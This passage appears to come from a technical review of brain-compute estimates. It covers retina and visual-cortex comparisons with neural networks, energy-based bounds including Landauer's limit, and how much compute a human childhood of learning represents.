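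Moravec offered chess as an independent check. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed chess moves as fast as a general-purpose machine running 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, about a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate of 10^14 for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and he concluded that the match supported his estimate. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, so the result is also compatible with a brain rate of 10^13, which would imply an efficiency of about a third, or 10^15, which would imply about one in 300.

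Moravec's other check compares speed with memory. Computers have tended to have about one byte of memory for each instruction per second, and a brain with 10^14 synapses storing a byte each would fit that pattern if it ran at 10^14 instructions per second. But Moravec attributes the pattern to customers wanting machines that respond on a human timescale, which gives no clear reason to expect brains to follow it too.

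### Deep networks fitted to the retina

Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina adjusts to light levels that vary over about nine orders of magnitude in a day. It anticipates where a moving object will be, responds when an expected flash in a regular series fails to arrive, and helps to suppress vision while the eye jumps between points. It probably has other functions that neuroscientists haven't discovered. Moravec's figure of 10^9 excludes the compute for these additional functions because his program doesn't perform them.

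Moravec also chose a coarse level of detail. His figures allow about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron in the brain, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real one. The figures are for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. In a later essay, *Ripples and Puddles*, he wrote that modeling every neuron would take more computation, perhaps a lot more.

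Researchers can avoid having to list the retina's functions by training a network to reproduce its output. Carlsmith examined two such networks. For each, researchers showed natural images to a retina removed from an animal, recorded the spikes of its ganglion cells, and trained the network to predict them. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) used salamanders and a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an entire image. Its predictions correlated with the real responses at above 0.7, and the retina's own responses have a reliability of only 0.8. Batty and colleagues (2017) used primates and a recurrent network, which feeds its earlier results back into the next step. It captured about 80% of the variation that a model could explain.

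Both networks need far more computation than Moravec's program. The salamander network takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP to predict one second of one cell's output. Most of that computation is in the first layer, which processes the image and can be shared by many cells. Predicting the same second for 2,500 cells together would take 2.24 × 10^10 FLOP, or about 10^7 per cell. Multiplying by a million ganglion cells, Carlsmith gets 10^13 FLOP/s for the retina. His estimate depends heavily on how many cells share a network. A typical experiment records 5 to 15 cells, and if only that many shared a network, the retina would need about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

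For the primate network, Carlsmith calculates about 10^5 FLOP for every 0.83 milliseconds, or 10^8 FLOP/s. He is unsure how the compute grows with the number of cells and assumes one network per cell, which gives 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina. But Batty and colleagues designed the network to be shared between cells, so this estimate may count much of the same computation many times.

These figures are 10,000 and 100,000 times Moravec's. Scaling them up from retina to brain by the same ratios gives 10^16 to 10^19 FLOP/s for the salamander network and 10^17 to 10^20 for the primate one. Both ranges are almost entirely above the 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s estimated by counting synapses and signals.

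The compute needed to match the retina could be higher still. Both groups tested their networks on a narrow set of small, black-and-white images. The networks do not adapt to changes in light, although one expert thought that adaptation would add little to the compute. They may also miss the way that cells fire together, and a salamander's retina may be a poor guide to a human one. Stephen Baccus, who worked on the salamander network, pointed out to Carlsmith that average accuracy scores do not reflect what a signal means, so a model could predict most spikes correctly and still miss a tiger hiding in the bushes.

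Stronger evidence suggests that the networks are bigger than they need to be. In 2001 Keat and colleagues used a much simpler model, which applies a weighted sum and a nonlinear step. For random flickering light, its spikes matched a real cell's about as closely as the cell's own responses matched each other across trials. Responses to natural scenes are harder to predict, and Batty and colleagues found that their recurrent networks consistently predicted them better than simpler models did. But nobody has shown that good predictions require networks this large.

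The salamander network also seems inefficient compared with ordinary image classifiers. EfficientNet-B2, a classifier designed to use little compute, needs about 10^10 FLOP/s to process ten colour images a second. That is half of what the salamander network uses on patches of 50 by 50 pixels, although the classifier's images have 60 times as many input values. The classifier detects edges and then identifies the object in the picture, which no retina does. Carlsmith would be somewhat surprised if the functions missing from Moravec's list multiplied the required compute by 10,000 or more. Part of the gap between Moravec's estimate and the networks' compute may exist because Moravec estimated the compute needed for a task, while the networks reproduce the exact spikes of particular cells.

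### Matching the visual cortex to image classifiers

Image classifiers can also stand in for part of the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. Dario Amodei suggested this comparison to Carlsmith. Some units in a trained classifier respond to curves or to edges at particular angles, as some neurons in the visual cortex do. The resemblance is close enough that researchers have used a network to design images that make neurons in one visual area of a primate's brain fire above their natural levels.

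To turn this into a FLOP/s estimate for the whole brain, Carlsmith starts with the 10^10 FLOP/s that EfficientNet-B2 uses to classify ten images a second, about as fast as people can recognise them. He estimates that the visual cortex has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, and that V1, the first area of the cortex to process the image, has 0.3% to 3%. The calculation also depends on what share of the visual cortex's capacity is used for the kind of classifying the network does, and on how much more compute the network would need to classify images as well as a person.

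| Estimate | Capacity used for classifying | Share of the whole brain | Extra compute to reach human level | Brain rate (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% of the visual cortex | 0.1% to 1% | 10 times | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Middle | 1% of the visual cortex | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 times | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| High | 1% of V1 | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

In the middle row, for example, human-level classification would take 10^12 FLOP/s. If that is between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the brain's computation, the whole brain needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s.

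The estimates of extra compute are mostly guesswork. The factor of 10 roughly accounts for the optic nerve's million fibres, compared with the network's 150,000 or so input values. The factor of 100 reflects the compute needed for a larger classifier that performs better on unfamiliar pictures. Carlsmith admits that he more or less made up the factor of 1,000.

Classifiers of that period matched people on a standard test with 1,000 categories, but people can probably recognise more than 10,000 kinds of object. In 2019 Barbu and colleagues found that networks did 40% to 45% worse on photographs chosen to remove the usual biases of such tests. The compute needed also depends on the task. A network that also located each object in the picture needed about 300 times as much compute per image as EfficientNet-B2.

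It is harder to estimate how much of the visual cortex does this job, because neuroscientists do not know everything the visual cortex does. Cadena and colleagues (2019) recorded 307 neurons in V1 of monkeys that were looking at pictures. The picture accounted for more than 15% of the variation in firing in only about half of the neurons, and the average in that half was about 28%. A network trained to classify images could predict roughly half of the variation that the picture accounted for. Multiplying the three fractions gives about 7% as the share of V1's activity that the network could predict.

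The visual cortex seems to do several things that an ordinary classifier does not. In experiments with mice, the animal's movements predict activity in V1, and the same neurons represent both what it does and what it sees. Mouse V1 also responds differently to identical landmarks depending on where in a virtual corridor the mouse thinks it is. Human V1 can fill in missing stages of a movement, and neurons in the visual cortex learn as they work.

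But the 7% does not establish what share of the brain's capacity the classifier replaces, because predicting a neuron's firing is different from doing its work. There may be no correct share. Carlsmith compares the question to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. A tiny fraction such as a millionth is no more meaningful than a large one, even though it sounds like a safe minimum.

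The same problem affects estimates based on other skills. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler took a speech recogniser that needed 10^9 FLOP/s, assumed that it did the work of at least 0.1% of the brain, and got 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. With a translation program and a share of 1%, he got 10^13. In 2005 Ray Kurzweil had got 10^14 from a program that locates sounds, assuming a share of 0.1%. Assuming a share ten times smaller would make each estimate ten times larger.

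### Whether the rest of the brain resembles the part

Moravec wrote in *Ripples and Puddles* that most of the brain remains mysterious, but that all its neurons seem to work about as hard as those in the visual system. He has also argued that the retina may do more computing for its size than the average piece of brain, because vision matters so much to survival. If so, scaling up from the retina would overestimate the brain's computing rate.

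Other differences may instead make the estimate too low. Compared with the cortex, the retina has fewer connections, fewer feedback loops, and probably less ability to change with experience. It is specialised for one set of tasks, and it has to fit inside the eye and let light through. It may also lack some types of dendritic computation found in the cortex. Carlsmith considers the difference in learning especially important, but how much compute learning adds depends on the brain's learning rules, which are unknown.

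Several retina specialists were nevertheless fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina. Markus Meister told Carlsmith that the retina is not particularly simple compared with other circuits and probably has a hundred types of cell. This makes it less likely that the retina is a misleadingly easy case, but it does not help decide whether to scale by neurons or synapses, which matters much more.

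Carlsmith gives these estimates less weight than the ones from counting synapses and signals, but he takes the visual cortex figures as weak evidence that his range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is not far too low. An estimate well above 10^17 requires assuming both that classifying images takes only 1% of V1's capacity and that classifying them at a human level needs about 1,000 times as much compute as EfficientNet-B2. Neither is impossible, but together they are a strong assumption.

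The networks fitted to the retina are some evidence for a higher brain rate, though Carlsmith considers this evidence weaker still. He notes that they are part of a pattern, since the deep network that Beniaguev and colleagues needed to imitate a single cortical neuron also led to a very high figure. Either neurons do more than simple models capture, or researchers have been using much larger networks than the job requires. Searching for the smallest network that can do the job would help to decide between these explanations.

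## Estimates from the brain's energy budget

An adult brain runs on about 20 watts, and researchers have used that figure to estimate its computing rate in two ways. Dividing the power by the minimum energy that physics allows for erasing a bit of information gives an upper limit of around 10^21 FLOP/s. Dividing it by the energy that a nerve signal uses gives about 10^15 signals per second. The results differ by a factor of roughly a million, but they do not conflict, because the first is only an upper limit.

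The 20-watt figure adds little uncertainty. Most of the estimates Carlsmith found were between 10 and 20 watts. A child's brain uses more energy than an adult's for part of childhood, but the difference is much less than an order of magnitude.

### The least energy for erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always releases heat. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least k × T × ln 2 joules into the surroundings, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.69.

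Suppose a computer resets a memory cell to 0, whether it held 0 or 1 before. The cell could have been in two states and can now be in only one, so its entropy, a measure of how many arrangements a system might be in, has fallen. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the cell lost, and they gain it as heat. Arithmetic erases information in the same way. Someone who sees only the sum 81 cannot tell whether the computer added 58 and 23 or 60 and 21.

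The brain's temperature is about 310 kelvins, so the minimum is

1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.69 ≈ 3.0 × 10^-21 joules per bit.

Dividing the brain's 20 watts by the minimum energy needed to erase a bit gives 6.7 × 10^21 erased bits per second, which Carlsmith rounds to 7 × 10^21. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, gives a higher figure of 1.6 × 10^22 because he puts the minimum at 1.3 × 10^-21 joules, less than half the correct value.

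By one loose estimate, 40% of the brain's 20 watts goes to housekeeping, such as making proteins and fats, rather than to processing information. Excluding that share lowers the ceiling to 4 × 10^21, a small change on this scale.

Most physicists accept Landauer's principle, but applying it to a brain is less straightforward. Landauer's original formula applies to a simple case, according to *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Open Philanthropy's notes from an interview with the Santa Fe Institute researcher. Wolpert thought a rigorous calculation for the brain would take a large research project.

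### From erased bits to FLOP

A computer that multiplies two 8-bit numbers and keeps only an 8-bit result starts with 16 bits and ends with 8, so it erases at least 8 bits. It could perform at most about 8 × 10^20 of these multiplications per second on 20 watts at body temperature. Carlsmith's bound near 10^21 FLOP/s comes from this calculation.

Real circuits also erase their intermediate results. Hänninen and colleagues calculated in 2011 that the most efficient of the digital multipliers they compared erases 8n² bits to multiply two n-bit numbers, or 512 bits when n is 8. Ordinary chips erase more, about one bit each time a transistor switches. An 8-bit multiplication takes about 3,000 transistors, and a 32-bit one takes more than 20,000. The table shows how many multiplications per second 20 watts would allow in each case.

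| What the computer erases | 8-bit numbers | 32-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Only the bits lost between inputs and result | 8 × 10^20 | 2 × 10^20 |
| Every step of an efficient digital multiplier | 1.3 × 10^19 | 8 × 10^17 |
| One bit for each transistor | 2 × 10^18 | 3 × 10^17 |

The lower rows depend on how engineers build multipliers. An analog circuit, which represents numbers as continuous currents, can multiply two 8-bit values with four to eight transistors. Carlsmith therefore gives little weight to the energy digital multipliers use.

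All the figures in the table describe computers, and a brain may work differently. Carlsmith illustrates this by adding a steel bridge to his comparison. Suppose that every brick needs a pound of mortar, and that the builders of an old bridge used 100,000 pounds of it. If the old bridge is made of bricks, 100,000 bricks are enough for a replacement, but if it is made of steel, the amount of mortar is no guide to the number of bricks needed.

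A bound on the brain rate therefore needs two further assumptions, neither of which follows from Landauer's principle. The first is that the smallest useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average, and the second is that one FLOP is enough to reproduce that operation. If both are true, 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s is enough to match a brain.

The ceiling rules out some literal readings of the higher estimates. Simulating a whole brain with the deep networks that Beniaguev and colleagues fitted to a single neuron would take 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. If each FLOP erased 8 bits, the total would be 1.6 × 10^22 bits per second, more than twice what 20 watts allows. Neurons therefore cannot be carrying out those networks' arithmetic the way an ordinary 8-bit computer would.

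Sandberg made a similar comparison for a simulation that runs the Hodgkin-Huxley equations separately at every synapse, which takes 1.2 million FLOP/s per synapse. For a brain with 100 billion neurons and 8,000 synapses per neuron, the ceiling is about 8 million erased bits per synapse per second. The simulation would reach that ceiling if it erased 7 bits per FLOP.

### Computing without erasing

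A computer can avoid erasing information by keeping enough of it to undo each step. If it adds 23 and 58 and stores the 23 alongside the sum, 81, it can recover the 58. This extra stored information accumulates during a long calculation, but the computer can clear it by running parts of the calculation backwards. As Carlsmith understands it, this reversible computing needs only a small multiple of the usual time and circuitry.

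In principle, then, a machine could perform any number of FLOPs while erasing very little. The philosopher of physics David Wallace gave Carlsmith the example of finding the two prime factors of a large number. This takes many FLOPs, but the task itself requires no erasure because each such number has only one pair of prime factors.

Several of the experts Carlsmith interviewed doubted that brains work this way. The physicist Jess Riedel pointed out that someone dodging a rock has to reduce trillions of photons to a choice between left and right, which means discarding almost all the information that reached the eye. Jared Kaplan, also a physicist, expected computing systems in general to erase about one bit per operation, because they can do few complicated things with a bit before erasing it. Paul Christiano was less sure that erasing is the natural default. He said that if evolution had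 found reversible mechanisms early, brains might have relied on them from the start.

The hardware requirements of reversible computing are a stronger reason to doubt that the brain uses it. Each operation has to waste almost no energy, whereas the V100 chip uses about a billion times Landauer's minimum for each FLOP. Brains are warm, their parts are large by molecular standards, and they rely on chemicals diffusing across gaps, which increases entropy. Their signals also have to be strong enough to stand out from noise. Even so, Michael Frank, who researches reversible computers, thinks some processes in the brain could be nearly reversible and contribute to its computing.

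### How far brains are from the limit

The parts of the brain that biologists understand best use far more energy than Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit. A typical spike in the cortex releases 10^10 to 10^11 kT, although it may carry only about one bit. Even a single molecule of ATP, the chemical that supplies most of a cell's energy, releases about 25 kT, or 36 times the minimum.

The brain's ATP use also sets an upper limit on its compute, lower than the one from Landauer's principle. The brain can use at most about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules per second. Christiano was very confident that a brain needs at least ten of them to do as much useful computing as one FLOP, which would put the brain's rate below 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. This argument rests on a judgement about biological machinery rather than on the minimum energy needed to erase a bit.

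Carlsmith says the arguments he finds most persuasive do not depend much on Landauer's principle, and he does not regard the result as a hard physical limit. He gives less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s, partly because his other methods mostly give lower estimates.

Sandberg tried to estimate how much information the brain actually loses, using Monteforte and Wolf's finding that a simple model of a neural network loses roughly one bit per neuron per spike. At that rate, 100 billion neurons firing once a second would lose 10^11 bits per second. Erasing that much information at Landauer's minimum would take 3 × 10^-10 watts, and the brain uses nearly 10^11 times as much. The model leaves out most of what neurons do, but the true loss could be a million times higher and still be far below the ceiling.

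*Necessary conditions for a self-reading loop* (Kopel, 2026), a study of what a physical system needs in order to re-read its own state, similarly concludes that the limit "decides nothing" at the speeds of neurons. In 25 milliseconds, roughly the timescale of a fast brain rhythm, the limit would allow each synapse to erase between 100,000 and a million bits.

In contrast, Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, put the brain's efficiency at 79% of what Landauer's principle allows. They derived this percentage from their doubtful estimate that the brain performs 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s, rather than measuring it. It can be reproduced by assuming that each FLOP erases 128 bits, the combined length of two 64-bit inputs, which gives a minimum power of 2.4 watts, or 79% of 3 watts. If each FLOP erased 8 bits, the efficiency would be 5%. At 128 bits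 per FLOP but only 10^15 FLOP/s, it would be about 0.01%.

### Dividing by the energy of a nerve signal

Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, started from the energy a nerve impulse uses. Many nerve fibres have an insulating coat with a gap about every millimetre, and the impulse jumps from one gap to the next. Merkle treated each jump as the brain's basic operation.

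The fibre's membrane stores electric charge like a capacitor, and each impulse discharges it. Merkle estimated the capacitance of one gap and one insulated stretch at 9 × 10^-13 farads and the voltage at 0.11 volts. The energy in a capacitor is half the capacitance times the voltage squared:

½ × 9 × 10^-13 × 0.11² ≈ 5 × 10^-15 joules.

He took the brain's power to be 25 watts and rounded it down to 10, because a good part of the energy does not go to useful computation. Dividing 10 watts by 5 × 10^-15 joules gives 2 × 10^15 jumps per second.

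Merkle then estimated how many synapses an impulse crosses per jump. People can recognise a picture in about a tenth of a second. At a millisecond per synapse, a signal can cross at most 100 synapses in that time. It travels about 100 millimetres in the same time, so it crosses about one synapse per millimetre. On this basis, the brain performs at most 2 × 10^15 synaptic operations per second.

The energy of a jump is better supported than this conversion. Merkle assumed small fibres and left out other uses of energy, so he considered his figure an upper bound, and unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of ten. But his chain of 100 synapses counts only those that a signal crosses in sequence. A nerve fibre branches and can pass the same impulse to thousands of synapses in parallel, which would raise the number of synaptic operations per millimetre, while a chain of fewer than 100 synapses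 would lower it.

Merkle's energy calculation produced a single figure, 2 × 10^15 operations per second. His final range, 10^13 to 10^16, is wider because he also considered estimates from the retina and from counting synapses, but Sandberg cites the whole range as the result of the energy calculation.

Sandberg describes a later calculation by the physicist Karlheinz Meier that uses the energy of a synaptic signal directly. Meier assumed that 100 billion neurons each fire once a second, at 10^-10 joules per spike, and that 10^15 synapses each receive one signal a second, at 10^-14 joules per signal. The spikes and the synaptic signals use 10 watts each, which adds up to the brain's 20 watts. The energies also agree with ATP counts of about 10^9 molecules per spike and 10^5 per synaptic signal.

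At Carlsmith's 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, Meier's 10^15 signals per second would need 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s. But Meier's synapse count and firing rate are both at the top of the ranges that the mechanistic method uses. With 2 × 10^14 synapses and one signal every ten seconds, synaptic signals would use only 0.2 watts at the energy per signal Meier assumed. The other 19.8 watts would have to go to something else, or each signal would have to use far more energy.

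Published figures for the energy of neural events vary widely:

- *Synaptic signals.* *Devices, Functions, and Applications of Artificial Neuromorphic Visual Systems*, a review of brain-inspired hardware, gives 10^-15 to 10^-13 joules per synaptic event. Dividing 20 watts by these figures gives 2 × 10^14 to 2 × 10^16 events per second.
- *Spikes.* Lennie estimated 2.4 × 10^9 ATP molecules per spike. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) gives 3.6 × 10^8, about a seventh as many, and concludes that the cortex could sustain 9.6 spikes per second, 60 times Lennie's main estimate.
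- *Synapses per second.* *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) divides the energy use of the primate cortex by its number of synapses and gets 160,000 to 280,000 ATP molecules per synapse per second. In a given region of a given animal's brain, this figure hardly changes as the animal grows up.

Converting the last figure to an energy per signal requires knowing the firing rate. The result is about twice Meier's 10^5 molecules per signal if a synapse signals once per second, and about twenty times Meier's figure if it signals once every ten seconds. Because an energy per signal derived this way depends on an assumption about how often synapses are active, it cannot independently check that assumption.

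### Moving signals and combining them

Dividing the brain's total power by the energy of one kind of event assumes that all the power goes to events of that kind. Researchers disagree about the actual share. In Lennie's energy budget, as Sandberg reports it, spiking uses about 13%, and keeping neurons and glia at their resting voltages uses 38%. *Direct energy consumption by inhibitory GABAA receptors*, a recent review, attributes more than half to synaptic transmission. At 10^-14 joules per signal, 13% of 20 watts would support 2.6 × 10^14 signals per second, and 50% would support 10^15.

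William Levy and Victoria Calvert divided the cortex's energy differently in 2021. They counted spikes and the release of chemicals at synapses as communication, and only the receiving neuron's combining of its inputs as computation. They estimated that communication uses 3.5 watts and computation 0.1 watts, a ratio of 35 to one. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) cites their work for a rounder figure, putting communication's share at about 95%.

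This is consistent with the finding that synapses use most of the energy, because Levy and Calvert count part of a synapse's work as communication. But it changes how to interpret Merkle's figure of 2 × 10^15 jumps per second. A jump along a nerve fibre moves a signal without combining it with anything, so the figure measures the brain's communication. It estimates computation only if we assume one synapse per millimetre.

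Computer chips have a similar imbalance. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, adding two 32-bit numbers may take about 2 × 10^-14 joules, while fetching them from memory can take about 64,000 times as much. Dividing a V100's 300 watts by the energy of an addition gives 1.5 × 10^16 operations per second, about 150 times the chip's real capacity. Some of this gap arises because the V100 is an older chip and has to multiply as well as add, but much of a chip's energy goes to moving data.

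Counting only the 0.1 watts that the cortex uses for computation would lower the limit method's ceiling from 7 × 10^21 to about 3 × 10^19 erased bits per second. That would still be thousands of times higher than most estimates from counting synapses.

### Operations per watt

Another common measure is the brain's efficiency in operations per second per watt. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, estimates this at 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per second per watt. A survey of 170 AI chips found most below the lower figure, although some that work with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approached or passed it.

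Olin-Ammentorp obtained this efficiency by multiplying 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by a firing rate of 0.7 Hz and dividing by 20 watts. Multiplying the efficiency by 20 watts therefore returns the same synapse-based estimate, 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14 operations per second. The figure is useful for comparing brains with chips, but it adds no evidence about the brain rate.

Sharma estimates that the brain performs 50 to 5,000 trillion operations per joule, which is equivalent to operations per second per watt. This is 14 to 140 times Olin-Ammentorp's figure. Both divide by 20 watts, so the difference comes entirely from the brain's rate of computation, which Sharma puts at 10^15 to 10^17 operations per second.

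Whether chips have matched the brain's energy efficiency depends on the choice of estimate. Sharma lists Nvidia's B200 chip at a peak of about 40 trillion 4-bit operations per joule. That is slightly above the top of Olin-Ammentorp's range for the brain and slightly below the bottom of Sharma's.

### Why the ceiling and the estimate do not form a range

The Landauer ceiling depends only on power and temperature, so it would be the same for any organ that used 20 watts at body temperature. The calculations by Merkle and Meier depend on how neurons use energy. If biologists found that a synaptic signal uses twice as much energy as they had thought, Meier's method would allow half as many signals, but the Landauer ceiling would not change.

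Combining the two calculations into an "energy estimate" of 10^15 to 10^21 FLOP/s would suggest that the brain's rate is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. Neither calculation gives any reason to favour the middle, 10^18. A tighter physical limit would lower the top of the range without changing what anyone knows about neurons.

Tables can create the same impression. Sharma lists the brain's operations per joule in the same column as the Landauer limit of 3.5 × 10^20 and describes the gap as about six orders of magnitude. The comparison is only qualitative, as Sharma acknowledges, because the limit counts erased bits and the brain's figure counts FLOPs.

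Using a figure near the limit method's ceiling as an estimate can greatly exaggerate the power a computer would need. In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss wrote that a computer with the capability of a human mind would take more than 10 terawatts, about half of humanity's power consumption. Sandberg could not tell which model of the brain Krauss had used, but he gives 25 billionths of a joule per operation as the average for computers of the time. At that efficiency, 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10^20 operations per second, which is close to the ceiling, while 10^15 operations per second would take 25 megawatts. Ten V100s can supply 10^15 FLOP/s on 3 kilowatts.

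## Multiplying by the years of growing up

Estimates of the brain's rate of computation differ by at least four orders of magnitude, while reasonable choices for the length of a childhood differ by a factor of about three. Adjusting for the differences between a child's brain and an adult's changes the estimate of childhood compute by less than a factor of two.

### How long a childhood lasts

Eighteen years at a brain rate of 10^15 FLOP/s come to 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Cotra used 30 years, which is close to 10^9 seconds, and got 10^24 FLOP. Byrnes describes her calculation in a 2021 essay, *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, and thinks 30 years is far too long. He argues that the smartest 15-year-olds are better programmers than most adults, and that they have not spent every minute learning efficiently. Fifteen years at the same brain rate would take 4.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

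Counting only waking hours lowers the total further, to 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP. This assumes a child sleeps ten hours a day on average, which leaves 3.3 × 10^8 waking seconds in 18 years. But the brain stays active during sleep, and sleep seems to help it store what it has learned, so this count may omit part of the learning.

Cotra calls her 30 years "subjective" because a simulated brain could run faster than a real one. At ten times normal speed, 30 subjective years would pass in three, but the total would still be 10^24 FLOP, since the computer would do ten times as many operations per second for a tenth of the time. AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game *StarCraft II*, took 14 days and about 10^23 FLOP to train. Byrnes calculates that the same hardware could perform 10^24 FLOP in 140 days, or about 80 subjective seconds per real second, if the brain's algorithms were as easy to divide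 among chips as AlphaStar's.

### Synapses and energy use at different ages

All these products assume that a child's brain computes at the adult rate from birth. But a newborn's brain uses less energy than an adult's, while a five-year-old's uses more and has more densely packed synapses.

Much of what is known about synapses in childhood comes from Peter Huttenlocher, who counted them in electron microscope images of brain tissue from people who had died at different ages. The cortex gains synapses quickly after birth and later loses many of them through pruning. According to *Development of the basic architecture of neocortical circuitry in the human fetus*, later studies by Huttenlocher and others found that synapse density peaks between the ages of 1 and 2.5. A first round of pruning follows, then a plateau, then a second round in late adolescence. *The synaptic hypothesis of schizophrenia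 version III*, a review of schizophrenia research, reports that density falls by about 40% from childhood through adolescence. A child at the peak would then have about 1.7 times an adult's density.

Energy use peaks later. *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* (Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues, 2014) combined PET measurements of glucose uptake with MRI measurements of brain volume, and found that the brain's glucose use is highest in childhood, when it equals about 66% of the energy the body uses at rest. *Why do humans undergo an adiposity rebound?* (Aronoff, Ragin and colleagues, 2022) gives the peak from that study as 167 grams a day for boys and 146 for girls, at about age five. Fully burning a gram of glucose releases about 15,600 joules, so these amounts equal an average of about 30 and 26 watts.

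A child's brain uses only about twice as much glucose as an adult's. Its share of the body's energy is about three times as large (66%, compared with 20% to 25% in adults), partly because a child's body is much smaller.

In Northwestern University's *A Long Childhood Feeds the Hungry Human Brain* (2014), Kuzawa attributes the peak in energy use to synapses, which he says reach their maximum at the same age. The direct counts show that synapse density peaks a few years earlier, but the brain keeps growing until about age six, so the total number of synapses could peak later than their density.

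### An integral by age

To allow for these changes, one can multiply the adult brain rate by the child's rate relative to an adult's and add up the results over 18 years:

childhood compute = adult brain rate × ∫ r(t) dt,

where r(t) is the ratio at age t. If r were always 1, the integral would simply be 18 years.

Jan Karbowski collected measurements of synapse density and glucose use in *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains*. The table below uses his figures for the frontal cortex, divided by the adult values. It assumes that each ratio changes steadily between measurements and reaches 1 at age 18. An "adult year" is the work an unchanging adult brain would do in a year. The totals come from unrounded figures.

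| Age | Length (years) | Synapse density (adult = 1) | Adult years, by synapses | Glucose use (adult = 1) | Adult years, by glucose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth to 14 months | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 14 months to 3.5 years | 2.3 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 3.5 to 12 years | 8.5 | 1.5 | 12.4 | 1.9 | 15.7 |
| 12 to 15 years | 3 | 1.3 | 3.8 | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| 15 to 18 years | 3 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
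| Whole childhood | 18 | 1.3 | 23.7 | 1.6 | 28.6 |

If an adult brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, childhood compute is 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP when the rate is scaled by synapses and 9 × 10^23 when it is scaled by glucose use, compared with 5.7 × 10^23 at a constant adult rate. Karbowski's figures for the visual and temporal cortex give nearly the same ratios to the constant-rate total, 1.3 to 1.4 for synapses and 1.6 for glucose. Starting the count before birth would add very little, because eight to ten weeks before birth the frontal cortex has about 6% of an adult's synapse density.

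The synapse counts come from few brains. According to *Rethinking schizophrenia in the context of normal neurodevelopment*, Huttenlocher's early study included only one brain from someone aged between 7 and 25, and one from someone between 25 and 50. In Karbowski's data for the temporal cortex, density falls below the adult level at 12, is well above it at 15, and then falls again. This more likely reflects differences between individuals than a real loss and regrowth of synapses. The classic counts also measure density rather than the total number of synapses, and *Pyramidal cell development*, a review of how the main neurons of the cortex mature, points out that they do not correct for the growth of the cortex. A baby's cortex is smaller than an adult's, so the same density means fewer synapses.

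The size of the glucose peak is in dispute. For a PET scan, researchers inject a radioactive compound similar to glucose and use a constant to convert its uptake into glucose use. *Trajectories of Brain Lactate and Re-visited Oxygen-Glucose Index Calculations* (Benveniste, Dienel and colleagues, 2018) investigated why young children seem to use about a third more glucose than their oxygen use can account for. The extra glucose could not all be going into new brain tissue, because the brain would then double in size within a month. The paper concluded that the constants were the most likely explanation, because the best-known childhood study had used a value well below modern ones. With modern values, the mismatch between children and adults disappeared.

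Other measurements suggest a smaller peak. The review *Glucose metabolism impairment as a hallmark of progressive myoclonus epilepsies* reports that six-year-olds' brains use only 25% more oxygen than young adults' do. *Imaging insights of FDG-PET from neonates to infants* reports that glucose use peaks at about 30% above the adult level. By contrast, Aronoff and colleagues estimated a peak of 143 grams of glucose a day from blood flow to the brain in 42 children, which is close to Kuzawa's figure for girls. They acknowledge that ultrasound studies find a much smaller childhood rise in blood flow. If the ratio peaks at 1.3 instead of about 2, childhood is equivalent to about 21 adult years of compute, or 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

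Glucose use may also rise for reasons other than signalling. Energy use per synapse hardly changes as most brains develop, but Karbowski found that in the human visual and temporal cortex it rises two- or threefold between the ages of about 3.5 and 15. He suggests that some of the extra energy supports the growth of the cortex. The glucose ratio therefore probably overstates the change in computation. Multiplying it by the synapse ratio would also count the extra synapses twice, since they are one of the reasons for the extra glucose use.

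It is also unclear whether the extra synapses should count at all. A five-year-old has more synapses per unit of cortex than an adult but is worse at most tasks, so a rate of computation high enough to match an adult's performance should be more than enough to match the child's. The extra synapses matter only if having spare connections to prune is part of how children learn, which is plausible but unproven.

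The choices about length and development affect the result much less than the brain rate does. At 10^15 FLOP/s, results range roughly fourfold, from 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP (counting only waking hours with a constant adult brain) to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP (counting all 30 years with the glucose adjustment). Changing the brain rate from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s multiplies the result by 10,000.

### Estimating the brain rate from communication

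Carlsmith briefly considers a fourth method, which starts from how quickly the brain moves information. A well-designed machine should move data about as fast as it can process them. If the brain is balanced in this way, the speed at which it moves information suggests how fast it computes.

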